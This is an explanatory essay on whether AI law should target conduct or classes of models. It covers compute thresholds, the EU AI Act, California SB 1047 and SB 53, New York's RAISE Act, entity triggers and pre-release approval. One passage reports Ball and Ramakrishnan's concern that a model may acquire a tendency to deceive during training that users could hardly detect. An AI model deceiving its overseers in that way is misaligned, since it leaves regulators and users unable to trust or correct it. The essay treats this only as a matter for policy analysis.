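# Should AI Regulation Target Conduct and Auditability Rather Than Types of Model?

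## The choice between regulating models and regulating conduct

AI regulation is the law and official policy governing how companies develop artificial intelligence and how people use it. Most of it is new. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that US state lawmakers introduced over 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150 of them. The bills vary widely. Some apply to a class of AI model, such as those trained with more than a set amount of computing, and some proposals would require an authority to approve such a model before its release. Other laws restrict what people, companies or AI systems do, regardless of the type of model. Applying such a rule to any system, large or small, means asking whether it stayed within defined bounds and whether anyone can show that it did.

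### Models, systems and agents

A model is a program that has learned patterns from data, whereas ordinary software follows instructions that a programmer wrote. The models in this debate are neural networks, made of layers of simple processing units that pass numbers to one another. Each connection between units has a strength, called a weight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that during training, an algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes, and repeats this over very large amounts of text, images or other data. After training, the weights are, for practical purposes, the model. They fit in a file, and anyone with that file and enough hardware can run the model.

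A model is of little use until someone builds something around it. *Recital 97* of the AI Act, the European Union's main AI law, says that a model is an essential component of an AI system but becomes a system only when further parts, such as a user interface, are added. ChatGPT, for example, is a system built on GPT models. The company that trains or releases a model is its developer, and the organisation that puts it to use is the deployer. OpenAI is both developer and deployer in the case of ChatGPT, while a hospital that builds a booking assistant on somebody else's model is only a deployer.

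An agent is an AI system that can directly affect the systems it is connected to. An agent with access to a bank account, for example, can send a payment itself, whereas a chatbot can only draft the instruction for a person to send. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, treats this ability as the important difference between agents and earlier generative AI.

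Rules that sort models into classes rely mostly on openness, scale or architecture. The developer of a closed model keeps its weights and sells access over the internet, whereas anyone can download, run and change an open-weight model. The Singapore document puts open-weight models 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the capability. Nobody can recall an open-weight model after release, and users can remove its safeguards more easily.

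Scale usually means training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, much of it for computing. Developers can also get better answers from the same weights by using more inference compute, the computation a finished model performs when it runs. Architecture is how a network's units are connected and how information moves between them. Most leading models use the transformer architecture, in which a mechanism called attention picks out the parts of the input that matter most for the task.

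### What a rule can target

A legislator can aim at the model, its design, its use, the company behind it, or conduct.

California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, is the usual American example of a rule that targets a class of models. According to *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), the bill would have required developers of models that took more than 10^26 FLOP to train to submit plans for preventing mass casualties or damage above $500 million.

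A rule on design sets standards for how developers build a system, and in its strictest form requires an authority's approval before release. In July 2026, the European Union amended its AI Act, in part to make the European Commission responsible for pre-market assessments of certain AI systems that its AI Office supervises.

Use-based rules apply when someone uses AI in a listed setting. Illinois, for example, has a law against discriminatory AI in hiring. Entity-based rules depend on characteristics of the company. Ball and Ramakrishnan offer sample wording that would cover any developer spending more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development. The plainest conduct rule is the law of fraud, which forbids a deception whether or not the fraudster used a language model.

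Real statutes mix these targets, because the trigger (the condition that makes a duty apply) need not match the duty. SB 1047's trigger was a class of model, but one of its main duties, taking reasonable care to avoid catastrophic harm, governed a company's conduct. Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss a variant in which training a single 10^26 FLOP model would bring a developer's whole operation under supervision, including how it guards against sabotage by its own staff. Someone can therefore object to compute as a trigger but accept the duty, or the reverse. People who argue about "regulating models" often don't make clear whether they mean the trigger or the duty.

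### Ball's three levels and the emotion example

In May 2024, Dean Ball, an American writer on AI policy, divided AI regulation into three kinds in *What GPT-4o illustrates about AI Regulation*, an article in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. Model-level regulation means formal oversight and approval of frontier models, the most advanced ones at a given time. Use-level regulation means a separate set of rules for each expected use, in classrooms, police departments, insurance companies and even household appliances; Ball saw the EU going this way. Conduct-level regulation, which Ball favoured, starts from the view that existing law already describes most of what people may not do. Theft is illegal whatever tool the thief uses, and legislators amend the law where AI makes a new crime possible or where an old rule has become a burden.

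Ball was responding to Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, and Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter. Hammond had written that rules based on use or risk sound friendly to markets but often end up with a far broader scope than rules about a specific technology. Mowshowitz agreed, arguing that to regulate use, an authority must check on everybody's use of everything, while a laboratory can comply once with a rule about the technology and leave its customers free. Ball replied that both had overlooked the option of regulating conduct instead of use.

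Ball's example came from that day's news, OpenAI's demonstration of GPT-4o, a model that could talk in real time and see through a phone's camera. In the demonstration, an OpenAI researcher asked the model to guess his emotional state from his face. Article 5 of the AI Act prohibits using AI to infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons, and this ban has applied since 2 February 2025. Ball observed that a person may lawfully read a colleague's expression, and asked why it should be illegal for ChatGPT to do the same and whether the ban made ChatGPT unlawful in every European school.

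The ban is narrower and less clear than Ball's reading suggests. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act*, it covers only inferences from biometric data, such as a face or a voice, so software that detects anger in a written complaint falls outside it. The same analysis says it is unclear whether the ban covers tools for which reading emotions is a secondary function, such as a meeting transcriber that can also report on mood. Ball's question about ChatGPT is similar and remains unsettled. The Commission has published guidelines on such points, but they are not binding, according to *Prohibited practices* by the Bundesnetzagentur, the German regulator.

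The EU's reasons for the ban also bear on Ball's comparison with a human observer. Legislators doubted that such systems work reliably, and they worried about the imbalance of power between employers and staff and between schools and pupils. A system that scores every employee on every call differs from a manager who notices a frown in scale and in what the employee can do about it, even if both "infer emotions". A legislator who accepts this could still write the rule without mentioning AI, by forbidding employers to monitor their staff's emotions. Hungary came close to this in the Budapest Bank case of 2022, before the AI Act existed, when its data protection authority applied general data-protection law and ordered a bank to stop analysing emotions in voice recordings. The case supports Ball's method, because an older law reached the harmful practice, but Ball's comparison would seem to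 rule out the resulting restriction.

Hammond raised a different point in the comments on Hyperdimensional. He conceded that conduct rules might well be better than use rules, but argued that they are broader in scope than a compute threshold and do not affect the case for using one to choose which laboratories the government should watch. Ball answered that approval before release would be the heaviest option under discussion and risked creating a central planning agency. By then the two were partly arguing about different things, since Hammond also opposed formal approval and wanted only oversight of the leading laboratories under national-security powers. Both accepted reporting requirements, at least for a time.

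### Three meanings of "conduct"

In the debate over AI regulation, "conduct" covers what a person does, such as murder, theft or fraud, as well as what a company does and what an AI system does. A regulator needs different evidence for each.

A court judges a user's conduct by what the user did and, usually, what the user intended. Because the model is a tool, a prosecutor who has a forged invoice and the accompanying emails does not need to know which model drafted them.

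A company's conduct consists of its decisions, procedures and omissions, such as whether it tested its product, reported an incident, or vetted the employees who handle its model's weights. California's SB 53 is partly a conduct rule. It lets the state's attorney general sue developers for up to $1 million if they fail to report safety incidents or follow their own published safety frameworks. A company can breach such a rule even if no user misbehaves and no harm results.

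For agents, "conduct" most literally means what the AI system itself does, but this sense is also the hardest to fit into existing law. An agent may send money to the wrong account without any user requesting it or any employee deciding on it. Courts cannot fine software, so a rule about a system's actions has to name a person or company responsible for them. California's AB 316 partly addresses this problem. Curl and Rozenshtein explain that it prevents defendants from escaping responsibility by arguing that the AI acted autonomously. The statute does not settle how to divide blame between the developer and the deployer, and they list causation and the division of liability among several actors as open difficulties.

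Two bans that the European Union added to the AI Act in July 2026 show how one prohibition can separate the three senses. They cover AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. A deployer breaks the law only by using a system for that purpose. A company that markets a system breaks it if the system is intended to produce such material, or if its design makes such material a foreseeable and reproducible result and the company lacks adequate safeguards. The case against the company can therefore depend on both what the system can readily produce and what the company did to prevent it. The test for the company also mentions training, architecture and capabilities, so even a prohibition defined by a harmful output leads the regulator to examine how the system was built.

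### Who favours which target

Investors in startups argue most insistently against rules on models. In *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* (2025), Matt Perault of the venture capital firm a16z argues that rules on development would leave the market to the incumbents, because large companies can assign dozens of lawyers and engineers to compliance and small ones cannot. He also argues that such rules do little for consumers directly, because a fraudster is liable whether or not the developer filed its paperwork. He adds that lawmakers put no such burdens on the protocols that carry web pages and email, and do not dictate how hammers are made, but still punish anyone who uses either to commit a crime.

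Perault's term "use" mostly matches what Ball calls conduct. Perault wants prosecutors to get better technical training and enforce existing laws on fraud, civil rights and unfair trade, and does not ask for a special code for AI in hiring or schools. The firm has a stake in the outcome, but that does not make the point about compliance costs wrong. The hammer analogy is a weaker argument. American law regulates some products, including medicines, one by one before they reach the market, and some AI systems, unlike hammers, can carry out a sequence of actions without their user present.

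Frazier and Reddie (2025), in *Why Context, Not Compute, is the Key to AI Governance*, prefer rules about the setting in which a system operates. They argue that small Fiats driven at 90 mph by inexperienced teenagers are more dangerous than a heavy Ford F-150 pickup driven at 10 mph by careful adults. Likewise, a small model in a clinic can do more harm than a large one confined to a laboratory. They would also examine whether a model's training data suits its intended setting, since a model trained on North American hospital literature may fail in a rural African clinic. Their position still allows compute to trigger closer scrutiny of data and purpose. The driving analogy has limits, because road law regulates vehicles as well as drivers, with crash standards and special licences for heavy lorries.

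US state law already tends to regulate AI according to how it is used. Whiteford's law firm briefing *AI Regulation is Moving from Models to Moments* (2026) gives the example of a model that summarises internal meetings, which raises familiar questions of privacy and contract. If the same model is connected to a hiring score or a credit decision, other duties apply. A federal framework would push the states further in this direction. According to the University of Turku's *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths*, it would still let them protect consumers but stop them from regulating model development or holding developers liable for misuse by others.

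Supporters of rules on developers reply that some faults start in the base model. If a base model has a security flaw, Curl and Rozenshtein note, every application built on it can inherit the flaw, and the developer is best placed to find it. Curl and Rozenshtein also acknowledge a weakness in this approach, since nobody has a good definition of "safe enough" for a general-purpose model. Deployers work in concrete settings, where a regulator can set a maximum error rate for a diagnosis and check it against real results. But regulating deployers leads many agencies to write their own rules, and a health chatbot that also answers insurance questions may face several of them at once.

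Ball's position had changed by July 2025, when he and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed a regime for the few companies at the frontier, triggered by company spending. They reasoned partly that if a model acquires a tendency to deceive, it will probably do so during training, before there is any user or use to regulate, and that users could hardly detect it later. They were also wary of use-based rules. HB 1709, a Texas bill, required impact assessments and risk management plans for AI that materially affects decisions such as hiring. They argued that its wording could have applied to an employer who merely advertised a job on social media, because an algorithm determines who sees the advertisement.

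This is a marked change from 2024, when Ball was content with the market, existing law and an informal channel through which laboratories could warn the government. It is still compatible with a preference for regulating conduct, if that means company conduct, since the proposed regime would focus mainly on what developers do. Ball and Ramakrishnan don't settle what the duties should be, which could range from simple disclosure to supervision as intensive as that of nuclear plants. They also admit that they have no very good answer to how the law should treat models well behind the frontier if dangerous capabilities spread to them.

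### Two agents that pay invoices

To compare these targets, suppose a firm uses two agents to pay its suppliers. One runs on a large closed model that the firm accesses through the developer's paid online service. The other runs on a small open-weight model that the firm has downloaded to its own computers.

Both do the same job in the same way. An invoice arrives by email, and ordinary software passes its text to the model with a list of available actions, such as looking up a supplier or requesting a payment. The model replies with a request, for example to pay a supplier $3,200. The software carries out the request and reports the result to the model, which goes on to the next step.

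The firm sets the same three limits for both agents. They may pay only approved suppliers, they may not pay more than $5,000 without human sign-off, and they may not send data outside the firm. Because the closed model runs on its developer's servers, processing any invoice would break the third limit, so the firm counts that service, which it has under contract, as inside the firm. Such limits follow common advice on agents. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* includes among its ten principles least privilege (an agent gets only the access its task requires), human oversight, and auditability (the agent leaves enough trustworthy evidence for an outsider to check what it did).

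How a rule applies to this pair depends on what it targets. A compute threshold may cover the large model but will miss the small one. A law on AI in hiring covers neither agent. An entity-based rule might cover the developers of both models, since a company that spends billions on research can also give away a small model. But such a rule would not cover the firm that pays the invoices. A conduct rule on payments applies to both agents and puts the duty on the firm.

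If either agent sends $40,000 to a stranger, the firm loses the same amount regardless of the model's size. But how a fault can be fixed depends on whether the model is closed or open-weight. The developer of the closed model can fix it for all its customers at once, while the firm has to fix its own copy of the open-weight model and can't fix the copies other people hold.

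## How laws pick out the models they cover

A compute threshold sorts the firm's two invoice agents only by the training compute of the model each one runs on. A legislator could instead use a model's capabilities, its training cost, or its developer's revenue or spending. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois all have laws on frontier models that are in force or take effect on 1 January 2027. All four start with compute, and the three American laws add the developer's revenue.

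### Estimating training compute

A developer can use the formula C = 6ND to estimate training compute before buying any of it. C is the compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model, mostly weights), and D is the number of tokens (the words and pieces of words in the training text). For each token, a standard network multiplies by every weight and adds the result to a running total, which takes two operations per weight. Calculating how to adjust the weights takes about four more per weight, for a total of about six.

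Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens of text takes about 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion, or 6.3 × 10^24, FLOP. Training one with 405 billion parameters on 15.6 trillion tokens takes about 3.8 × 10^25. Meta released models of roughly these sizes in 2024. The smaller one falls below the EU's threshold of 10^25 and far below California's threshold of 10^26. The larger one used almost four times the EU's threshold, but would have needed about 41 trillion tokens to reach California's.

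The formula describes a single training run. It leaves out failed runs, training text that another model wrote, and much of the trial-and-error training that now follows the main run. A legislator has to decide whether to count each of these.

### The triggers in four laws

The AI Act has two compute thresholds. The lower one is used to help determine whether a model is general-purpose. It is 10^23 FLOP for models that can, for example, generate language, according to the European Commission's *Learn more about guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. The Commission's consultation draft had proposed 10^22, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025).

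The upper line, 10^25 FLOP, helps pick out "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", the Act's term for the most advanced or most influential ones. Under the wording reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*, a model belongs to this class if technical evaluation finds that it has "high impact capabilities", or if the Commission decides, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel, that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The law presumes high impact capabilities above the line, but a model below it can still qualify by either route. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* (Bullock et al., 2024) lists some of the criteria the Commission weighs, including the number of parameters, benchmark results (scores on standard sets of test questions) and the number of users.

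California, New York and Illinois define a frontier model in almost the same words (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025; New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*; Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*). It is a foundation model (one with broad training data, general output and many possible tasks) that took more than 10^26 operations to train. The count includes later fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of examples, and reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good results. None of the three laws provides a way to cover a model below that threshold.

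Whoever trains such a model is a "frontier developer". A developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year is a "large frontier developer" and has more duties. New York's legislature originally combined the 10^26 compute threshold with a training cost above $100 million, but the final version adopted California's definition, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Illinois used the same compute threshold in the act its governor signed in July 2026, according to *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* by the law firm Latham & Watkins.

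In each case, most of the duties concern the company's conduct.

| Law | Compute trigger | Company trigger | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Presumption above 10^25 FLOP, with other routes below it | None | Company conduct: assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents |
| California SB 53 | Above 10^26 | Fuller duties above $500 million revenue | Company conduct: publish and follow a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days |
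| New York RAISE Act | Above 10^26 | Fuller duties above $500 million revenue | Company conduct: as in California, but report within 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | Above 10^26 | Fuller duties above $500 million revenue | Company conduct: as in New York, plus a yearly outside audit from 2028 |

The state duties still depend on the model. A large developer's framework must cover its frontier models, and the developer has to report only incidents that involve those models. California encourages developers to report incidents with their smaller models but does not require it. A company covered by SB 53 can therefore release a model to which almost none of the law applies.

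### SB 1047 and o1-mini

The figure of 10^26 operations comes from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025. The order used it as a placeholder until the Department of Commerce could write a better standard, and set a lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. According to Bullock and colleagues, the most capable models of 2024 had used 5 × 10^25 operations or fewer, so a model above 10^26 would have been unfamiliar. Nobody had found that models become dangerous at 10^26. Ball and Ramakrishnan report that most supporters of SB 1047, the vetoed Californian bill, defended the number only as a rough stand-in for "the generation after GPT-4".

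SB 1047's drafters knew its compute threshold would become outdated, and they tried two ways to fix this. The May 2024 version also covered any model that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024, which would have included efficient models that used less compute. After complaints that the bill would stifle innovation, legislators removed that test and required that a model both exceed 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train at average cloud prices. Bullock and colleagues point out that this replaced a safeguard against covering too few models with one against covering too many.

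The $100 million cost floor would have made no difference at first, because a training run of 10^26 operations already cost more than that. It would have mattered as computing became cheaper. If 10^26 operations cost exactly $100 million and prices then halve, a developer can use 2 × 10^26 before reaching the floor. The effective compute threshold therefore rises without an amendment, which exempts smaller companies but also some models that the legislature had meant to cover.

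In September 2024, the month of SB 1047's veto, OpenAI released o1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. A much smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models at mathematics and coding. People disagreed about whether SB 1047 would have covered o1, but Ball and Ramakrishnan conclude that it almost certainly would not have covered o1-mini.

A paper by Microsoft researchers put o1-mini at about 100 billion parameters, a figure OpenAI has not confirmed. By the formula, a model of that size would have needed about 167 trillion tokens of pretraining (the main stage, in which a model learns to predict the next token) to reach 10^26 FLOP. Leading models of the time used around 15 trillion, according to *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025). Reinforcement learning would have added some compute, but hardly enough to close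 the gap.

The case is good evidence that the line missed a capable model, but weaker evidence that the model was dangerous. Coding skill matters for cyberattacks, but high marks in mathematics don't make a catastrophe likely. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that the most powerful models of the following years would probably be above any line drawn in 2025. They object that by then the line would also catch many models no longer at the frontier, while small, strong ones might still fall below it.

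### Capability that the training count misses

Training compute was a fair guide to a model's ability when developers improved models mainly by making them bigger, but they now have several other ways to improve them.

Inference compute is the clearest gap. Suppose the firm lets its small open-weight model draft ten readings of a difficult invoice and choose the one that most of the drafts support. Accuracy will probably rise, but the model's training compute stays the same. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives a larger hypothetical case, in which repeated sampling and longer reasoning let a model trained with 10^24 FLOP match one that would otherwise need 10^26. The EU threshold and the old executive order attach no duty to inference, and the definition that the three states share doesn't mention it. Using this gap does cost the developer money, because extra inference adds an expense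 every time somebody asks a question, whereas training is a one-off expense.

Reinforcement learning raises a different problem, because a law can count the compute it uses. Developers once devoted roughly 99% of training compute to pretraining. Ball and Ramakrishnan report that by 2025, industry observers put the later stages at 10 to 20% of the total. The state laws count compute from these stages, which can decide whether a model is covered. Suppose pretraining takes 8.5 × 10^25 FLOP. If later training makes up 1% of the total, the total is about 8.6 × 10^25, which is below the threshold. If later training makes up 20%, the total is about 10.6 × 10^25, which is above it. But an operation used for reinforcement learning may add more ability than one used for pretraining, so two models with the same total can differ greatly in ability.

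In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, and the small model picks up much of the large one's skill for a fraction of the compute. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, lists distillation among the ways around a threshold. The state definitions count the operations used in the training run and in later changes to the model, but don't mention those the large model used to generate the training examples. A company that distils its own covered model still has duties for the original, including when it uses the original internally. The gap matters more if another company does the distilling, because that company may have no covered model.

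Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether dozens or hundreds of small models running in parallel are less dangerous than a single large one just because each took less compute to train. They also imagine a developer with a highly capable agent that has no knowledge of how to make biological weapons and a much weaker model that has that knowledge. Neither may be very dangerous without the other. A rule could add up the compute of all the models that run together, but that total would vary by customer and task, so nobody could know it before release.

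### Counting and gaming

Even within training, people can disagree about what to count. Training runs often fail partway and restart from a saved copy, and Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the repeated work counts twice. They also ask whether an experimental technique counts if it added nothing. If models come to learn continuously after release, ordinary use becomes training. A covered model might also discover a better architecture that the developer uses to build a new model below the threshold. These questions can all be answered, but a statute that depends on the total needs an answer to each.

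Ball and Ramakrishnan feared in 2025 that states would define covered models differently, so that a model could be covered in one state but not in another. So far, legislatures have avoided this by copying one another's wording. The remaining risk is that agencies and courts will interpret that wording differently.

A fixed compute threshold also gives companies a reason to stop just short of it. If the threshold is 10^26, a company whose best model would land near it can stay under by training with 9.9 × 10^25, only 1% less compute. A company planning a run ten times larger would have to give up most of its compute. Gaming is therefore more likely among followers than among leaders, at least until the followers learn to get frontier results from less compute.

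*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) offers a precedent from farming. EU law restricted crops altered with recombinant DNA, so seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation, which cause random mutations and can produce the same commercial traits. These methods may be no safer than the one they replaced. The AI Act partly guards against similar avoidance by AI developers, since the Commission can designate a model below the 10^25 FLOP threshold. The American states would have to amend their laws to cover such a model.

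### Lines that age

The more familiar complaint is that a fixed compute threshold covers more and more models. According to the law firm Crowell's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, only a handful of models exceed the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP today, but analysts project about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. The European threshold is ten times lower, at 10^25 FLOP. According to Ansari's hardware paper, the training compute of frontier systems doubles every six months. At that pace, it would grow from the European threshold to the American one in only about 20 months.

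The Commission can change the threshold for "systemic" AI models without new legislation. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany have pressed for a higher threshold to relieve local companies, and that experts including Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, support a revision along with a way to rebut the presumption. In February 2026, a review of the threshold was among the Commission's priorities for the year, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission had still not committed to a change by April, although observers expected tens of models to cross the threshold within months.

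US export controls on supercomputers in the 1990s show the risk of delay. The government defined a supercomputer by how many theoretical operations it could perform per second. Bullock and colleagues recount how ordinary commercial machines soon passed the limit. The government raised it repeatedly, until the measure itself stopped making sense and the controls did little for several years.

Giving an agency the power to update the threshold helps, but US agencies usually have to publish a proposal and answer public comments, which takes from several months to several years. Since the Supreme Court's 2024 *Loper Bright* decision, courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute, so a legislature that wants an agency to change the threshold should say so expressly. California chose a more cautious arrangement. From January 2027, its Department of Technology must review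 the definitions every year and recommend changes to the legislature, which must act for them to take effect. The department must consider whether a developer can tell before training that the law will apply, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Compute does better than most alternatives on all three criteria.

### The case for compute as a first filter

The main argument for using compute is that a developer can calculate it before training, from the planned model size (N) and amount of data (D), using C = 6ND. The developer can then prepare its safety framework before the model exists, and a regulator can know which projects to ask about. Caputo adds that pretraining follows "scaling laws", regular relationships between compute, data and a model's error rate, which let governments roughly forecast what the next large run will produce, but warned in January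 2025 that this predictability would fade if progress came increasingly from other techniques.

Compute is also hard to fake cheaply. A chip that sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second, roughly what Nvidia's H100 manages in training, would need almost 8,000 years to perform 10^26 of them. To reach that total, a developer has to run about 8,000 such chips for a year, or 32,000 for three months, and pay for the electricity. Cloud companies already record chip-hours and power draw for billing. Bullock and colleagues judge compute the best technical measure, ahead of parameter count and dataset size, partly because it tracks performance most closely and developers can't easily manipulate it.

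Training compute can be measured, but according to Ansari's hardware paper, the European, American and British arrangements all relied on developers' own figures, with no independent technical check. Billing records help when a company rents from a single cloud provider. They help much less if it spreads the work over several or owns its data centres. Concealing a very large run outright would be difficult, but a dispute over whether a run came to 0.9 or 1.1 times the limit could be hard to settle.

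SB 53 doesn't cover small firms because they can't afford a training run costing hundreds of millions of dollars. A startup that fine-tunes somebody else's frontier model is also outside the law, because California's definition depends on how much compute the developer itself used. This partly answers startup investors' complaint that rules on development favour incumbents. A well-funded newcomer whose first large model crosses the threshold would still be covered, but it would at first have only the lighter duties, since it would have little revenue.

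Most defenders of compute thresholds use them to decide which few models deserve a closer look, and don't claim that compute measures danger. A tax authority might similarly pick large companies for audit without assuming that they all cheat. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari strongly criticizes thresholds as a complete regime but still finds them useful for this first sorting. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out that imperfect proxies are often easier to administer and more predictable for companies than direct measures of capability. They also describe pretraining compute as a good example of a proxy that went wrong once reinforcement learning and inference became more important.

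Wang and colleagues would allow a technical trigger only if three conditions hold: rules that ignore the technology are impractical for the risk in question; the risk is severe, plausible and traceable to the technology; and the benefits exceed the harms. A compute trigger for the invoice agents fails this test because a $5,000 payment limit works for any model. But a penalty comes too late once a model has helped someone make a biological weapon, so a regulator has reason to examine in advance the models most likely to give such help.

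Wang and colleagues also object that a threshold could cover harmless work, such as large climate models. This is a fair criticism of a threshold based on compute alone, but not of the state laws, which cover only foundation models designed for general output.

How much error is acceptable in a threshold depends on what the law requires once a model crosses it. A developer whose harmless model crosses California's threshold has to publish some documents and report serious incidents, which is a modest burden. If the developer instead had to wait for an official's permission to release the model, the same error could delay the release by months. Under either rule, missing dangerous models that fall below the threshold is a problem. Adjusting the threshold can't eliminate it, because lowering it to catch more small dangerous models would also catch many more harmless ones.

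### Capability triggers

A capability trigger depends on what a model can do, so it tracks the danger more closely. The AI Act's evaluation route works this way, as does the classified US benchmark for covered models. Executive Order 14110 also had a broad definition of this kind, which covered models that performed well at tasks posing a serious security risk, such as helping non-experts make chemical or biological weapons. Such a trigger doesn't go out of date when developers learn to do more with less compute, and it would have handled o1-mini correctly.

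A trigger based on a model's tested abilities comes late, because nobody can test those abilities until training has largely produced them. It can therefore govern release but not much of development. The measurement is also open to dispute. General benchmarks often don't resemble the tasks people give models in practice, as Wang and colleagues note. A model trained on specialised data may score badly on general tests and still be dangerous in one field. A developer that faces heavy duties above a certain score will also have a strong reason to dispute the test.

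Ball and Ramakrishnan identify a worse problem. If finding a dangerous capability brings a developer under the law, the developer has an incentive not to look for one, or not to tell anyone about it. Governments and the public currently learn most of what they know about these dangers from the companies' own research, so a badly designed trigger could reduce the information the law depends on.

A law can weaken developers' incentive to avoid testing for dangerous capabilities by letting others report a model, as the AI Act's scientific panel can do by alerting the Commission. Another approach is to consider capability only after other criteria have brought a developer under the law. SB 53 identifies large developers by compute and revenue, so their test results don't change whether it applies. It then requires each one to state in its framework how it defines and tests for dangerous capabilities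 and what it will do if it finds them. The company still sets its own thresholds and may set them high, but it must publish its approach and may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

A definition can also measure capability relative to other models. Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI as general-purpose models and systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of benchmarks. This threshold rises as the best models improve, so it doesn't become outdated. But a developer can't tell from its own plans whether it will be covered, because that depends on what its competitors release.

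Bullock and colleagues also discuss classifying models by whether regulators already understand them. US chemicals law treats any substance missing from an official list as new, and a manufacturer needs permission to make it. Similarly, a model could count as frontier until regulators know its abilities. This comes close to the real reason for monitoring frontier models. But somebody would have to decide when a model is familiar enough, and until then the law would probably rely on compute.

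### Entity triggers

Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording picks out companies rather than models. It covers any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on research, or plans to in the current year. Companies at the frontier change more slowly than their models do, and a legislator without technical training can follow research budgets more easily than training methods. The regulator also doesn't have to decide when a modified model becomes a new one, because it can require a company to report regularly on any important new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in any of its models.

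They compare this with the way the United States regulates banks and medicines. A manufacturer's later actions rarely make a medicine riskier once it has left the factory, so it makes sense to regulate each product. A failure in one of a bank's processes can make a safe financial product dangerous overnight, so regulators watch the whole institution. An AI developer is more like a bank if its risks come from weak security, disloyal staff or experiments on unreleased models. Once it has published a model's weights, it is more like a drug manufacturer, because it can no longer change the copies.

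Companies could try to dodge a spending threshold by splitting their research among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking, labour and company law already have tests for common control, and that so few firms are at the frontier that a sham would be easy to spot. The state laws take the same approach by counting affiliates' revenue.

The $1 billion research spending trigger still depends on definitions more than its proponents suggest, because an accountant has to know which research counts toward the total. The sample wording refers to models intended to show abilities "comparable to or surpassing that of typical human cognition", which is vaguer than a count of operations. This hardly matters for a very large AI laboratory, which would pass the threshold on any reading, but it could matter a good deal for a diversified technology company whose AI research is spread over many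 products.

An entity trigger also misses small companies with powerful models, though revenue and spending tests miss different ones. A laboratory that has raised billions from investors but sells nothing would meet Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending test but not the $500 million revenue test, even if it were training the largest model in the world. SB 53 would still require it to report critical incidents, but not to write a safety framework.

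Under the state laws, the fuller duties apply only to developers that meet both the compute and revenue thresholds, which keeps the number of covered companies low. Ball and Ramakrishnan mention that a law could instead cover developers that meet either of two conditions. If those conditions were 10^26 FLOP or $1 billion of research spending, OpenAI would almost certainly have been covered in 2024, whatever the size of its models. Whether o1-mini was also covered would depend on whether the duties extended to everything the company built or only to models above the compute threshold.

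## Approval before release

Under design approval, an authority or certifier has to accept a model or system before anyone releases or uses it. The frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois don't require developers to get permission before releasing a model. Requiring approval delays releases, and a dangerous model that gets through also carries an official endorsement. In 2026 the United States got something close to design approval for its most capable models, although the presidential order behind it expressly disclaims licensing.

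### The steps of an approval

An applicant for approval first submits an exact description of what it wants approved. A drug company names a compound, a dose, a factory and an illness. An AI developer would have to decide whether to submit only the model's weights or the whole finished product, including its safeguards, standing instructions and tools.

Next, the applicant may run tests and submit the results as evidence, or the authority may run its own. The authority then decides, ideally against a published standard and within a deadline. It can attach conditions to an approval, such as limiting the first release to a small group of customers or requiring the applicant to report accidents. The rules also have to specify which later changes need a fresh approval, since few products stay unchanged after the decision.

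Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, contains only some of these steps. The Federal Register text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), makes submission voluntary. A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides, using a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities. The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together.

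The 30 days are counted back from the release to partners, which may come well before the public launch. A developer that plans to give banks and utilities access on 31 July could give the government access on 1 July and launch the model publicly in September. Earlier drafts set 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

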